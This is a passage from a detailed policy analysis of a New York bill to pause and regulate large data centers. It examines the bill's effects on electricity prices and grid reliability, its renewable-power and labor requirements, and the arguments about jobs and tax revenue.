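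New power plants would normally bring prices down, but few are being added. POWER Magazine reported that only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the July auction. The State of New Jersey found that investors were wary because nobody knew how many data centers would be built and because PJM was considering major changes to its market. So data centers can raise prices both by adding demand and by making it harder to predict.

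Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024, according to Utility Dive. That total includes energy and transmission, which Bowring argues data centers have also made more expensive. An adjustment covering every cost in New York's bill would need a separate estimate for each.

Bowring's preferred solution would avoid much of this estimating. Data centers would contract for their own new power plants, and PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for data centers that could not. Other customers would not pay for capacity bought for data centers. New York could not impose a similar system by state law, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, has to approve NYISO's market rules.

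### The study that found lower prices

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted retail electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in states where demand shrank. This seems to contradict the PJM figures. According to the American Public Power Association, the relationship held up in a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors.

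The obvious explanation is that these states had fixed costs that new customers could help cover and enough spare capacity to serve them cheaply, as in the first case in the table. Most of the years in the study came before PJM's capacity prices jumped, and the higher prices first took effect in June 2025, after the study's data end.

The design also makes it hard to detect the harm that the PJM monitor measured. Data centers in Virginia also raise the price of capacity in Maryland and New Jersey, because all three states buy from the same market. A comparison between states would miss a price increase that affected them all equally. Virginia might even compare well with the other states, because its utilities can spread the cost of their wires over more sales, while customers elsewhere pay the higher capacity price without that benefit.

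There are two other reasons to be careful. Cheap electricity attracts data centers and factories, so low prices may have partly caused the growth. And an average price can fall without any existing customer saving money. If existing customers keep paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for 50 million MWh, and new data centers buy 10 million MWh at 8 cents, the average drops to 18 cents.

Both findings can be right, because the study measures retail prices when the country mostly had power to spare, while the monitor measures one wholesale cost after PJM's grid ran short. New York's position over the next decade looks much more like PJM's.

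### New York's forecast shortage

NYISO's expected summer margin has fallen from 2,227 MW to 417 MW in less than a decade. Plant closures account for more of the drop than new data centers do. NYISO's *2025 Q3 Short Term Reliability Process Report* forecasts shortages through 2030 unless planned projects are finished. It also says the Danskammer power plant in the Hudson Valley may have to stay open until January 2027 to keep the region supplied.

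In draft results from July, NYISO's long-term study, *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), assumes that New York will add about 2,700 MW of large loads by 2036, including factories as well as data centers. It finds that the state would be about 200 MW short of what it needs in 2033 and more than 1,800 MW short in 2036. By then, power shortages would be expected on about six days in ten years, while the reliability standard allows an average of no more than one.

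Earlier studies mostly found problems in places transmission lines could not supply, such as New York City. The new study still finds a shortage there, growing from about 130 MW in 2031 to more than 1,800 MW in 2036. But it also finds that the whole state would have too few power plants, so putting data centers upstate would not avoid the problem.

The study shows why the bill's word "attributable" would be difficult to apply. Popa and Burrell identify three causes: the 2,700 MW of large loads, about 2,600 MW of old power plants that may stop running, and 517 MW of small gas plants that the New York Power Authority plans to retire. Either removing the large loads or keeping the old plants running would eliminate the 2036 shortage of about 1,850 MW. A calculation like the PJM monitor's could therefore attribute the entire shortage to data centers, but it would be equally sound to attribute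 it all to the aging plants.

The PSC would have to choose a rule for assigning responsibility for the shortage. If it did so in proportion to these three causes, large loads would be responsible for about 46 percent. Data centers would be responsible for less, because that figure includes chip factories. The bill exempts manufacturing, so a chip factory could raise the price of power as much as a data center of the same size and owe no adjustment. Fuel prices also complicate the calculation. New York gets all of its fossil fuels from outside the state, so wars and other disruptions can raise its electricity prices, as the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* points out.

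A data center's effect on the grid depends on how it operates as well as its size. NYISO's previous long-term study, in 2024, at first projected a shortage in 2034. The shortage disappeared in the final version, after NYISO assumed that some large loads would cut their demand when the grid was strained, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO* coverage. NYISO now cautions that many data centers may be unable to cut their demand by much. If new demand arrives before the power plants and lines to serve it, NYISO expects the state to rely more on expensive plants and emergency measures, which would raise costs for everyone.

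These forecasts support the bill's premise that data centers could raise New Yorkers' electricity bills. They also suggest that preventing a price increase would work better than charging data centers for it afterwards. A data center could avoid most of its effect on capacity prices by switching off, or running on batteries, for a few dozen hours a year, but the bill does not require its new rates to reward this.

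### The Public Service Commission's own case

The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) is already working on the same problem in Case 26-E-0045, which carries out an initiative Hochul announced in January 2026. The PSC wants data centers to pay the costs they impose, but it also wants to speed up connections, keep the grid reliable and find ways large customers could lower everyone's rates. Its options include changing how utilities share costs, adding special charges and limiting data centers' demand when the grid is strained.

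| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| February 12, 2026 | The PSC opens the case |
| April 13 and May 13, 2026 | Comments and replies are due |
| September 17, 2026 | The PSC issues a draft scope for an environmental review |
| October 28, 2026 | Staff hold a technical conference |
| November 16, 2026 | Earthjustice asks for a second conference |
| February 12, 2027 | Deadline for a staff white paper with recommendations |

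The case has prompted much discussion but no new rates. The New York State Reliability Council (2026), which sets the state's grid reliability rules, and others filed comments in May. The environmental impact statement that the PSC began planning in September will cover possible changes to how utilities share costs, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). The statement also serves as the study that Hochul's executive order requires.

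Some groups doubt that the PSC is asking the right questions. Earthjustice complained in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) that speakers at the October conference assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 to 2040. It wants another conference on renewable energy and argues that the review focuses too much on grid connections and too little on bills, air and water. The City of New York has also filed comments criticizing the review's scope.

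The public can comment on the white paper before the commissioners decide what to adopt. The PSC's secretary can extend the deadline. New rates before the second half of 2027 would be quick, but even the second half of 2027 is well ahead of the bill's June 2030 deadline.

The PSC can create a separate customer class for data centers without the bill. Existing law lets utilities group customers by how much power they use and what they use it for, with the PSC's approval, and the 2018 rates for cryptocurrency miners did much the same thing on a small scale. The PSC's proceeding is also broader than the bill. It can cover chip factories and other large loads, set a threshold other than 20 MW, and reward data centers for cutting their demand. It can also deal with developers who file several requests for one project, which the bill's rate rules do not address.

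The PSC has said only that it "may" adopt most of these measures, and it has to balance them against its goal of attracting businesses. Its priorities could also change, because the governor nominates its members. The bill would require full cost assignment no matter who sat on the commission, and a utility that delayed could not raise its rates.

The yearly adjustment is the only rate rule that the PSC seems unlikely to adopt on its own, because it would have to defend a contested estimate every year and could be sued each time. Hochul could simplify the bill through a chapter amendment that keeps the separate class, makes financial guarantees mandatory, and replaces the adjustment with a requirement that data centers either cut their demand at peak times or pay for new capacity. This would protect other customers from most of the same costs without requiring the PSC to calculate what prices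 would have been without data centers.

Federal regulators could still change how much control New York has over who pays. In October 2025 FERC asked for comments on a proposal to take over from the states the oversight of connecting large loads to the transmission system. It has since questioned whether NYISO's methods for dividing transmission costs shift costs onto the wrong customers, according to slides from NYISO. In November 2026 five regional grid operators filed plans with FERC for connecting large loads (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). A state rate class can divide up a New York utility's transmission charges, but FERC decides how large those charges are.

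## Renewable power, payments to host communities and labor standards

Data centers would still face four sets of permanent rules after the freeze ended. The rules' size thresholds range from 1 MW to 20 MW, and two of the sets would apply to existing data centers even if they never expanded.

| Rule | Smallest data center it applies to | Does it apply to existing data centers? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW | Yes, after a period to comply |
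| Renewable power | 5 MW | Yes, from 2030 |
| Construction wages, apprenticeships and American steel | 5 MW | Only when they expand |
| Host community program | 20 MW | Only when they add at least 20 MW |

### The renewable power standard

A data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more would have to get at least one third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030 through 2034, two thirds from 2035 through 2039, and 90 percent from 2040 on. An independent verifier acceptable to the PSC would check this every year. The bill starts the first step in 2030, though Cuddy & Feder give the year as 2032.

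The New York State Senate text lets data centers meet the renewable power standard "whether through contract or on-site generation", as Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* reports. Some press accounts incorrectly report that data centers would have to produce their own power. A separate rule does require them to generate as much renewable power on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". For most large data centers this would be very little. Solar panels covering a 300,000-square-foot roof would supply less than 1 percent of a 100 MW data center's electricity.

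The bill uses the definition of renewable power in the New York State Senate's *Establishment of a renewable energy program* (2023), a section of existing law. The definition covers solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal and tidal power, as well as fuel cells that run without fossil fuels, but does not include nuclear power.

### What a 100 MW data center would need

A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. The table shows how much wind or solar capacity could produce each required share. It assumes turbines produce 26 percent of their theoretical maximum over a year and solar farms 20 percent, roughly what NYISO data imply for New York in 2025.

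| Years | Renewable power required per year | If all from wind | If all from solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2034 | 292,000 MWh | 130 MW | 170 MW |
| 2035 to 2039 | 584,000 MWh | 260 MW | 330 MW |
| 2040 onward | 788,400 MWh | 350 MW | 450 MW |

The wind and solar farms on New York's grid produced 8.1 million MWh in 2025. This data center would eventually need almost a tenth of that, and Stream's 500 MW project at STAMP would need about half. NYISO expects at most 2,880 MW of large loads by 2040. If these were all data centers running constantly, they would need 22.7 million MWh a year, nearly three times the 2025 output. The true figure would be lower, because NYISO's forecast includes chip factories, which the standard does not cover.

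### Where the power would come from

New York has trouble building enough renewable power for its existing customers. State law calls for 70 percent renewable electricity by 2030, but an official review found that the state would probably miss this target, according to WAMC's *New York falls behind on meeting its renewable energy target* (2024). In 2025, dams, wind farms and solar farms produced 24 percent of the power generated on the state's grid. That figure excludes imports and the state's 7,590 MW of rooftop and community solar, which has grown much faster than large solar farms.

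In September 2026 the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA) awarded contracts to 13 large renewable projects, according to Enerdata's *New York (US) awards contracts for 1.7 GW of renewables and storage* (2026). Walton's *NYSERDA taps 950 MW lithium batteries, 700 MW renewables* (2026) reports that they total about 700 MW of solar, wind and hydroelectric capacity. If the projects perform like the state's existing wind and solar farms, they will produce 1.2 to 1.6 million MWh a year, enough to meet the 2040 standard for about two 100 MW data centers. NYSERDA also chose 950 MW of batteries, which can store renewable power but not generate it.

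NYSERDA received 25 proposals in its fifth offshore wind round but ended it in February without awarding a contract, according to Ocean Energy Resources' *New York ends fifth wind solicitation without contract awards* (2026). Windtech International puts the state's whole pipeline at 61 large projects with more than 9 GW of capacity. Some of these projects may never open, and federal tax incentives are expiring, so data centers that sign contracts later may pay more.

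The standard is also lower than the one the state sets for its electricity supply as a whole. To reach 70 percent renewable electricity in 2030, New York would need another 613,000 MWh of renewable power for each new 100 MW data center. The bill would make the data center buy 292,000 MWh, less than half of that.

Buying renewable power to meet the bill's standard might not lead anyone to build a new wind or solar farm. New York's dams produced 24.3 million MWh in 2025, and their power counts toward the standard. A data center in St. Lawrence County could sign a contract with an existing dam, leaving the dam's previous customers to buy power from gas plants. The bill does not require the renewable power to be new, to come from New York, or to match the hours when the data center uses electricity. A data center could buy extra solar power in July to offset gas power on January nights.

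Senator Gonzalez acknowledged part of this problem in the first version of her 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, which included a finding that power purchase agreements may not directly reduce a data center's emissions. The PSC might be able to require contracts with new plants when it decides which verification to accept, but a chapter amendment would be more reliable.

### Objections to the renewable standard

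The Business Council of New York State objects that the standard excludes nuclear power, even though state law requires the electricity system to have zero emissions by 2040, not to be fully renewable. If the goal is to cut emissions, the objection is right. Nuclear plants supplied 21 percent of the power generated on New York's grid in 2025, and they run day and night, as data centers do. Yet a data center that bought all its power from a nuclear plant would violate the standard. But emissions are not Gonzalez's only concern. In the amended findings of her 2025 bill, she also argues that data centers make it harder for the state to reach its renewable energy targets, and nuclear power does not count toward the 2030 target either.

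The council also argues that many sites have no room for renewable power. It estimates that a solar farm for a 20 MW data center could need more than 500 acres. That is about right if the data center got all its power from its own solar farm, but the bill requires only what is feasible and allows contracts for the rest. The word "feasible" could still cause disputes. A developer with 100 spare acres could fit roughly 12 to 25 MW of solar panels on them, but if the land was good farmland, the panels would add to the loss of farmland that people in Oneonta worry about.

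The burden on small operators may be a bigger problem. A 5 MW data center would need up to 14,600 MWh of renewable power a year from 2030, about the output of an 8 MW solar farm. Its owner would have little bargaining power with the developer of a large wind farm, and yearly verification would cost more per megawatt than at a large site. IBEW Local 43, which represents electrical workers in central New York, argues in *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation* that large, predictable loads can make renewable projects economically viable. This argument supports requiring large data centers to buy renewable power, but only weakly supports applying the same rule at 5 MW. The PSC could help by letting small operators buy renewable power together.

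### Efficiency goals and waste heat

NYSERDA would have one year from Hochul's signature to set "reasonable" efficiency goals for the design and operation of data centers. It would work with NYISO, the PSC and the state's Climate Action Council, and update the goals every year. The bill applies the goals to all data centers, which means 1 MW and up, although Gonzalez's June 2 press release gives the threshold as 5 MW.

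Engineers usually measure a data center's efficiency by dividing all the electricity it uses by the amount its computers use. A site that draws 13 MW to run 10 MW of computers scores 1.3. If better cooling saved 1 MW, the score would fall to 1.2.

The bill does not specify a measure for the goals, but it requires them to align with the state's climate law, which limits emissions from the whole economy. In the 2026 budget, the legislature added a target of cutting emissions to 60 percent below 1990 levels by 2040, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026). There is no obvious way to turn that target into a standard for a cooling system. NYSERDA would also have to consider the extra water that evaporative cooling uses to save electricity.

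Data centers already operating when Hochul signed the bill would have two years to comply. Those that opened within the following year would have one year. The bill does not specify when these periods begin. The Business Council assumes that the two years would start when NYSERDA adopted the goals. If both periods started at signing, NYSERDA could publish the goals with only a year left for existing sites and no time left for new ones.

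The council objects that these "goals" are really mandates and could force existing data centers into expensive retrofits. The bill does require operators to comply, but sets no specific penalty for missing the efficiency goals or the renewable standard. Gonzalez's earlier bill called improving data centers' efficiency a critical need. A chapter amendment could keep that aim while giving small or old sites more time to comply.

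The goals would have to address reusing waste heat. A data center can send warm water through pipes to nearby buildings, where heat pumps make it hot enough for heating. Over a six-month winter, a data center drawing a steady 1 MW gives off about 4,400 MWh of heat, enough for roughly 200 homes. But someone has to build the pipes, and the heat has little use in summer. The Business Council argues that reuse is practical only for the largest data centers near buildings that need heat, and that operators often choose sites far from other buildings. This is a good reason for NYSERDA to exempt remote sites, and it probably could, because the goals have to be reasonable.

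### The host community program

New large data centers, and existing large ones that add at least 20 MW, would have to fund improvements in the city, town or village where they are built. An existing 15 MW data center that added 25 MW might not have to, because it was not large before the expansion and is not clearly new.

| Purpose | What the data center could fund | How much it would have to fund |
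|---|---|---|
| Home energy | Heat pumps, heat pump water heaters, solar panels and batteries | An amount the PSC sets |
| Community infrastructure | Broadband, drinking water systems, community-owned renewable power, transmission lines, and control of the data center's noise and pollution | An amount the PSC sets |
| Water protection | Measures against pollution, water shortages and strain on sewage systems, such as closed-loop cooling | Whatever is needed to fully prevent the harm |

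The bill sets no dollar amount, but separate state guidance uses $1 million per megawatt. The PSC would consider residents' preferences, the data center's expected electricity and water use, and the size of the community. It would have to prioritize low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities. The data center would submit audited accounts of the fund each year. The Long Island Power Authority would run a similar program in its territory.

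The program grew out of the New York State Senate's *Homegrown Energy Act*, whose findings describe hyperscale data centers as good for the economy but a strain on the grid and on household bills. The act would have required the data centers to offset all of their electricity demand by paying for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in homes. The June bill dropped the requirement for a full offset and added community infrastructure to the program.

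Supporters see home upgrades as a way to free up power. Rewiring America (2026), a nonprofit that promotes electric homes, claims that household technologies could provide enough new capacity for the expected growth in data centers. The Building Decarbonization Coalition and 46 other organizations praised the bill's program in the *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026) and urged the state's economic development agency to add home upgrades to its own framework for community investment.

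A program limited to host communities could offset only a small part of a large data center's demand. Matching a 100 MW data center at peak demand would take 20,000 home batteries delivering 5 kilowatts each, and most would run out within a few hours. Lansing has only 11,000 residents. Heat pumps save electricity when they replace electric baseboard heating, but they add to winter demand when they replace oil or gas furnaces. NYISO reports that winter peaks are already growing faster than summer ones. Upgrades could still lower residents' energy bills, which may be reason enough to fund them.

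The list of community infrastructure could let a developer receive credit for controlling its own noise and pollution, which a town might otherwise require as a condition of approval. It might also give credit for a transmission line that mainly served the data center. The PSC could prevent this by counting only spending beyond what other rules require. Like the hearing rule, the program would leave out the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, although the water protection measures might help the Nation indirectly.

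The main problem for developers is uncertainty, because nobody could calculate what Cuddy & Feder call an impact fee until the PSC finished a proceeding that has no deadline. A fixed amount per megawatt would make costs easier to predict, although it would ignore differences between projects. IBEW Local 43 supports community benefits but would rather the money went to substations, grid repairs, energy storage and worker training.

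### Wages, apprentices and steel

Developers would have to pay the prevailing wage to construction workers who build a data center of 5 MW or more or expand one to that size. The prevailing wage is the hourly pay and benefits that New York sets for each trade on public projects, usually based on union contracts. Developers could avoid the wage requirement by signing an agreement with a construction union before hiring began and using only contractors who accepted its terms.

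Contractors working on a data center would have to pay the prevailing wage but could be nonunion, although Newsday (2026) describes the bill as requiring union labor. Developers would also have to use apprentices, or training programs in industries without apprenticeships. Workers who clean, guard or maintain the buildings would receive the prevailing wage too, but the bill sets no wages for the technicians who run the computers. The same wage rules would generally apply to community infrastructure projects costing at least $1 million.

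The iron and steel would have to be made in the United States, including nearly every step from melting to coating. The bill has no exception for products that American mills do not make or cannot deliver in time. It also does not exempt projects already under construction from the labor rules, so a developer might have to change its wages and suppliers partway through.

The Business Council argues that New York has never required prevailing wages on private projects that receive no state or local aid, and that requiring them would raise costs significantly. The effect on a large AI data center's total cost could be small, because much of the money goes to computers and electrical equipment. If construction labor made up 10 percent of the cost and the requirement raised labor costs by a fifth, the total would rise by 2 percent. The increase would be smaller where developers already use union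 labor. Gonzalez defends the standards by arguing that working people should share in the benefits of new technology.

A narrower rule could apply only to data centers that accept tax breaks. Minnesota and Washington have considered this approach, according to MultiState, and IBEW Local 43 also wants New York to tie public incentives to prevailing wages. A rule like this would address the council's objection while still covering projects such as Stream's, which have sought large subsidies.

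### Why construction unions still opposed the bill

Major construction unions opposed the bill despite its labor standards. Hours after legislative leaders announced on June 2 that it would pass, the unions began a campaign to stop it or persuade Hochul to veto it, Newsday reported. Gary LaBarbera, president of the state Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, acknowledged that the labor standards were strong but firmly opposed the one-year freeze. IBEW Local 43 told legislators that the state could protect customers through rates and financial guarantees without sending jobs elsewhere.

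The national electrical workers' union takes the same view and urged its members to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction and for labor standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. Not all unions outside construction agree. A speaker from National Nurses United called the unchecked growth of AI data centers a crisis for public health and workers' rights. In New York, NY Renews, whose members include labor groups, supported the bill.

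The building trades' position makes sense for their members. An electrician could lose a job to the freeze in 2027, while the wage rule would mainly help on later projects, some of which union workers would have built anyway.

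## Whether a pause would cost New York jobs and investment

The business case against the bill also centers on the building trades' fear that work will go to other states. Opponents argue that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, that developers who cannot build in New York will build elsewhere, and that much of the investment will never return. Most of their statements address the February moratorium bill or the governor's July order, but the argument applies at least as strongly to the June bill, which covers smaller projects than the order.

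### Who makes the case

In February the Niagara USA Chamber (2026) told Hochul that data center projects are highly mobile, and that when a state creates uncertainty they "do not wait. They relocate." It named Ohio, Texas and Maryland as states protecting electricity customers without stopping construction. After the July order, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition predicted that jobs and investment would go to other states, according to Fox Business' *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, said the order signaled to developers that New York was closed for business. In its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the New York Building Congress, the construction industry's association, warned that tens of thousands of jobs are at stake, that workers often follow projects out of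 state, and that New York could lose investment in its grid "forever".

Local officials with a project at stake also objected. The day before the vote, Rivers (2026) reported in *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers* that Mark Masse, who runs the Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), had called the bill an "egregious infringement" on local decisions. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, accused Hochul of creating a hostile atmosphere for business and rejecting the world's fastest-growing industry, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. Blakeman would let local governments make their own deals with technology companies if the economic benefits were large enough, Izaguirre (2026) reported.

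### How many jobs a data center brings

Data centers employ far more people during construction than afterwards. Stream's project at STAMP would employ 1,200 construction workers over five years and then 125 permanent staff, according to Rivers. GRE, a development group for the Rochester region, advertises more than 6,000 construction jobs for the same project. The two figures probably describe the same work, because 1,200 workers for five years equal 6,000 years of employment.

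Other large projects also have small permanent staffs. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by a summer intern at the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, reports that a 100 MW campus typically has 100 to 200 permanent employees. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 1,500 construction workers and 357 permanent positions. By Hill's ratio, a 500 MW data center would employ 500 to 1,000 people, so Stream's estimate of 125 is low by comparison. Stream builds data centers for other companies to use, and its estimate may leave out those companies' employees.

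The developer of the Niagara Digital Campus, a $1.5 billion data center proposed for 53 acres in Niagara Falls, promises 550 permanent jobs, according to *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Parlato, 2026). That is more than 50 times as many jobs per dollar as Stream expects. The promise looks high even if the $1.5 billion leaves out the computers. A report by the consultant MRB Group (2025) gives a total of 19,238 jobs over 20 years, but it counts each job once for every year it lasts. That works out to an average of 962 jobs at a time, with 771 in the final years.

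Consultants usually produce totals like these with input-output models. The models start with a project's own jobs, then add jobs at its suppliers and jobs supported by what all these workers spend, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. The economist Michael Hicks objects that the models assume every hire is a new job for the region. He argues in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that many of the people a data center hires would otherwise have worked elsewhere nearby.

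The Building Congress's estimate of "tens of thousands" of jobs requires generous assumptions. Stream expects to need 2.4 construction workers per megawatt. At that rate, developers would directly employ tens of thousands of people only if they built most of the 12,000 MW in NYISO's queue at the same time. NYISO expects at most 2,880 MW by 2040. If all of that were data centers, they would employ about 6,900 construction workers for five years and, by Hill's ratio, roughly 2,900 to 5,800 permanent staff, in a state with about ten million jobs.

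### What economists have measured

To measure the net effect on jobs, economists compare counties that got a data center with counties that did not. This comparison can mislead because developers choose places that are already growing. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright therefore used 52 data centers that developers announced and later canceled, since those sites had presumably attracted developers for similar reasons. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes their results, which cover about 1,500 data centers from 2003 to 2024. A county's first large data center raised employment in data processing by 56 percent over a decade, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

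These results replaced more optimistic ones. In May, Bahar and Wright (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that a data center raised total private employment by 4 to 5 percent, using about 770 data centers and a different method. Anyone citing that figure for New York is relying on a version that Bahar and Wright have since revised.

Hicks studied Texas's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and found no statistically significant net gain in information jobs when data centers opened. Data center jobs grew, but other information jobs in the same counties seem to have declined by a similar amount. However, each opening added about 195 nonresidential construction jobs.

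Two other studies are more favorable to data centers. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted where data centers would go based on where long fiber-optic cables had been cheap to lay and easy to connect to. They found lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, along with higher wages, house prices and water use. Electricity prices rose later. Warehouses may explain some of these gains, because cheap fiber routes often follow railroads, which can also attract warehouses. They found that their measure did not predict county growth before the data center boom, but warehouses were also expanding during the boom.

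Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* describes research that compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment in the counties with data centers was about 0.9 percent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher in the longer term, with larger gains in better-off places than in rural ones. In a county with 25,000 jobs, about the size of Genesee's economy, those averages would be 225 additional jobs at first and 875 later.

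The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the opponents' claim. A typical data center probably adds at most a few hundred lasting jobs to a rural county, and may add more in a city. The results may not apply well to New York's largest proposals, because few of the data centers in these studies were close to 500 MW.

### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Tax revenue is a better argument for data centers than jobs. A data center is valuable property that brings few new residents who need schools or roads. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets about 38 percent of its general-fund revenue from data centers that occupy about 4 percent of its commercial parcels, according to Hill. No New York county could expect as much, because Loudoun is in the center of the world's largest data center cluster. But one very large project could still matter to a small rural county's budget.

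How much the public gains from a data center depends on how much tax it waives. Stream is seeking exemptions of about $716 million each from state and local sales tax, and $31 million from mortgage tax. If workers at STAMP earned $100,000 a year each, construction wages would total $600 million, and the 125 permanent staff would earn $375 million over 30 years. The tax breaks would be worth about one and a half times both payrolls combined.

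Supporters of the bill have emphasized the tax breaks for Stream's data center. *We know a lot about bad tax breaks in Western New York*, from the Buffalo research group Partnership for the Public Good, suggests that they may be the most expensive subsidy per job in the country's history. Barnhart's *Let's Talk About STAMP*, which criticizes the project, adds that the Rochester area's transit authority would miss out on $6.2 million. But the waived taxes are a loss only if Stream would have built the data center without the tax breaks. Otherwise, local governments would never have collected the money.

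Research on other industries suggests that subsidized companies would usually have built without the subsidy. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates and concluded that about 12 percent of subsidized investment depended on the subsidy, with a plausible range of 2 to 25 percent, according to Hill. For data centers, Brookings reports that state incentives amount to about 2 percent of construction investment in counties where cloud and AI companies build for themselves. Power, land and fiber decide where those companies go. In counties where landlords build data centers and lease out space, the figure is 62 percent, so incentives may well affect the decision. Stream is closer to a landlord, so its tax breaks may matter more than Bartik's average suggests. Hochul has proposed ending the state's sales tax exemption for large data centers, which would test this.

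### The $500 million estimate for Genesee County

According to one widely repeated claim, losing Stream's project would cost Genesee County nearly $500 million over 30 years. Estimates of what the project would pay have changed several times.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Cost of the project | Payments to local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GCEDC staff | $6.3 billion | $218 million over 20 years |
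| February 2026 | GCEDC | More than $11 billion | $285 million over 30 years |
| May 2026 | Thomas Snyder, a local landowner | Not given | More than $500 million over 30 years |
| June 2026 | GCEDC | Nearly $20 billion | About $700 million over 30 years |

The March 2025 estimate, from Rivers's *GCEDC staff recommends Project Double Reed data center project at STAMP* (2025), is for the smaller data center that Stream later canceled. Snyder's estimate is the closest to the $500 million claim. He gave it in a letter to the editor of Orleans Hub, *Data center would bring jobs, enormous revenue and other benefits* (2026), and did not explain how he arrived at it.

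Two calculations based on the agency's February estimate give a similar number. If Stream's payments grew in proportion to the cost of the project, the estimate would rise from $285 million to about $500 million. Orleans Hub also reported in February that Stream would pay about $18 million a year in sales tax on its electricity, split between the county and the state. If the county received half, that would add $270 million over 30 years, for a total of $555 million. GCEDC's *Projects* page lists a draft cost-benefit analysis from January 30 and a later update, so the agency has probably done the calculations. The agency also has an interest in the result, because its fee rises with the cost of the project.

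Whichever figure is right, the loss would be smaller than it sounds for three reasons. The $285 million and Snyder's estimate are for the county, the town and the school district together. The money would also arrive over three decades, which reduces its value today. At 4 percent interest, $500 million in equal yearly payments is worth about $290 million now. And local governments would lose all of it only if Stream abandoned the project. If the data center opened one year late and then paid the same amounts, the delay would cost them about $11 million in today's money.

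The county could also use the site and its power for something else. Bradley Wells, a manager at Stream, acknowledged to Orleans Hub that a manufacturer at STAMP could employ many more people, although he was making a point about traffic. Snyder's letter argues that the 100 MW left over after Stream's project could supply nine more plants the size of the Edwards Vacuum factory there. At that rate, Stream's 500 MW could supply 45. The county has not found 45 such factories in the 14 years since it first reviewed the park, so they are not a realistic alternative, but the comparison is a reason to be careful with the power.

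A figure of $10 billion in halted development has also circulated. Fox Business reports critics' warnings about "billions" but gives no total. Just three projects, at STAMP, Tonawanda and Niagara Falls, have announced costs totaling nearly $23 billion. But developers count costs in different ways. Riverview's 300 MW project in Tonawanda would cost $6.7 million per megawatt, while Stream's project would cost $38.8 million per megawatt.

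Stream's figure probably includes the computers. At the state's sales tax rate of 4 percent, an exemption worth $716 million implies purchases of $17.9 billion, or 92 percent of the project's cost. Most of that money would go to manufacturers of chips and electrical equipment, few of them in New York. The $10 billion figure is therefore too low as a total of announced plans, and it is far more than a one-year pause would cost the state's economy.

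### Whether developers would leave

The governor's order has been in force since July, so it is an early test of whether a pause drives projects away. No developer seems to have publicly moved a large New York project to another state because of it. The Niagara Falls developer was still promoting its data center three days after the order. WKBW's *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility* (2026) shows that Riverview's proposal in Tonawanda was still active a week after the order.

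Stream has the most to lose from waiting. The project's opponents said in a statement that Stream's state applications were incomplete when the order took effect (Orleans Hub, *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* reports that the company still wanted to build in early December. The deadline Ashley reported for its land purchase falls four months before the one-year order ends. Stream would have little reason to buy the land if it expected to leave.

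Five months is too short to tell whether a pause would reduce jobs and investment in New York. Developers can drop a site without announcing it, and nobody can count the projects that companies might have proposed in the state but didn't. Izaguirre notes that New York has not been a destination for the biggest data centers so far. The state may therefore have little to lose from a pause, though a pause may also keep it from catching up.

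Projects also fail in states without a pause. Roth (2026), in *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project*, reports that in November a developer dropped plans for a $10 billion data center on 423 acres in Delhi Township, Michigan, after a local backlash. Kertscher (2026), in *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped*, describes a company that did not pursue a deal after a town official insisted on a public process. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, reviews 42 local ordinances and ballot measures in 24 states, 33 of them passed in 2026. A developer that left New York could still go elsewhere, but fewer places would welcome it than a few years ago.

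The risk of relocation is greatest for projects nearly ready to build. A company that needs computing power in 2027 may care more about a year's delay than about a tax break. Masse said Stream could break ground within weeks if it got its local approvals. Most developers in NYISO's queue are much further from construction, so a year without DEC permits would overlap with a wait they already face.

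### Whether they would come back

A data center built in Ohio will stay there, so New York could permanently lose some projects. But the Building Congress's claim that the state would lose investment "forever" is right only if companies also stop looking for new sites there. The Niagara USA Chamber's own letter gives reasons to doubt that they would. The Chamber praises western New York's cool climate and cheap hydroelectric power, which will still be there in a year, and cites a former Yahoo data center in Lockport that still operates under new owners.

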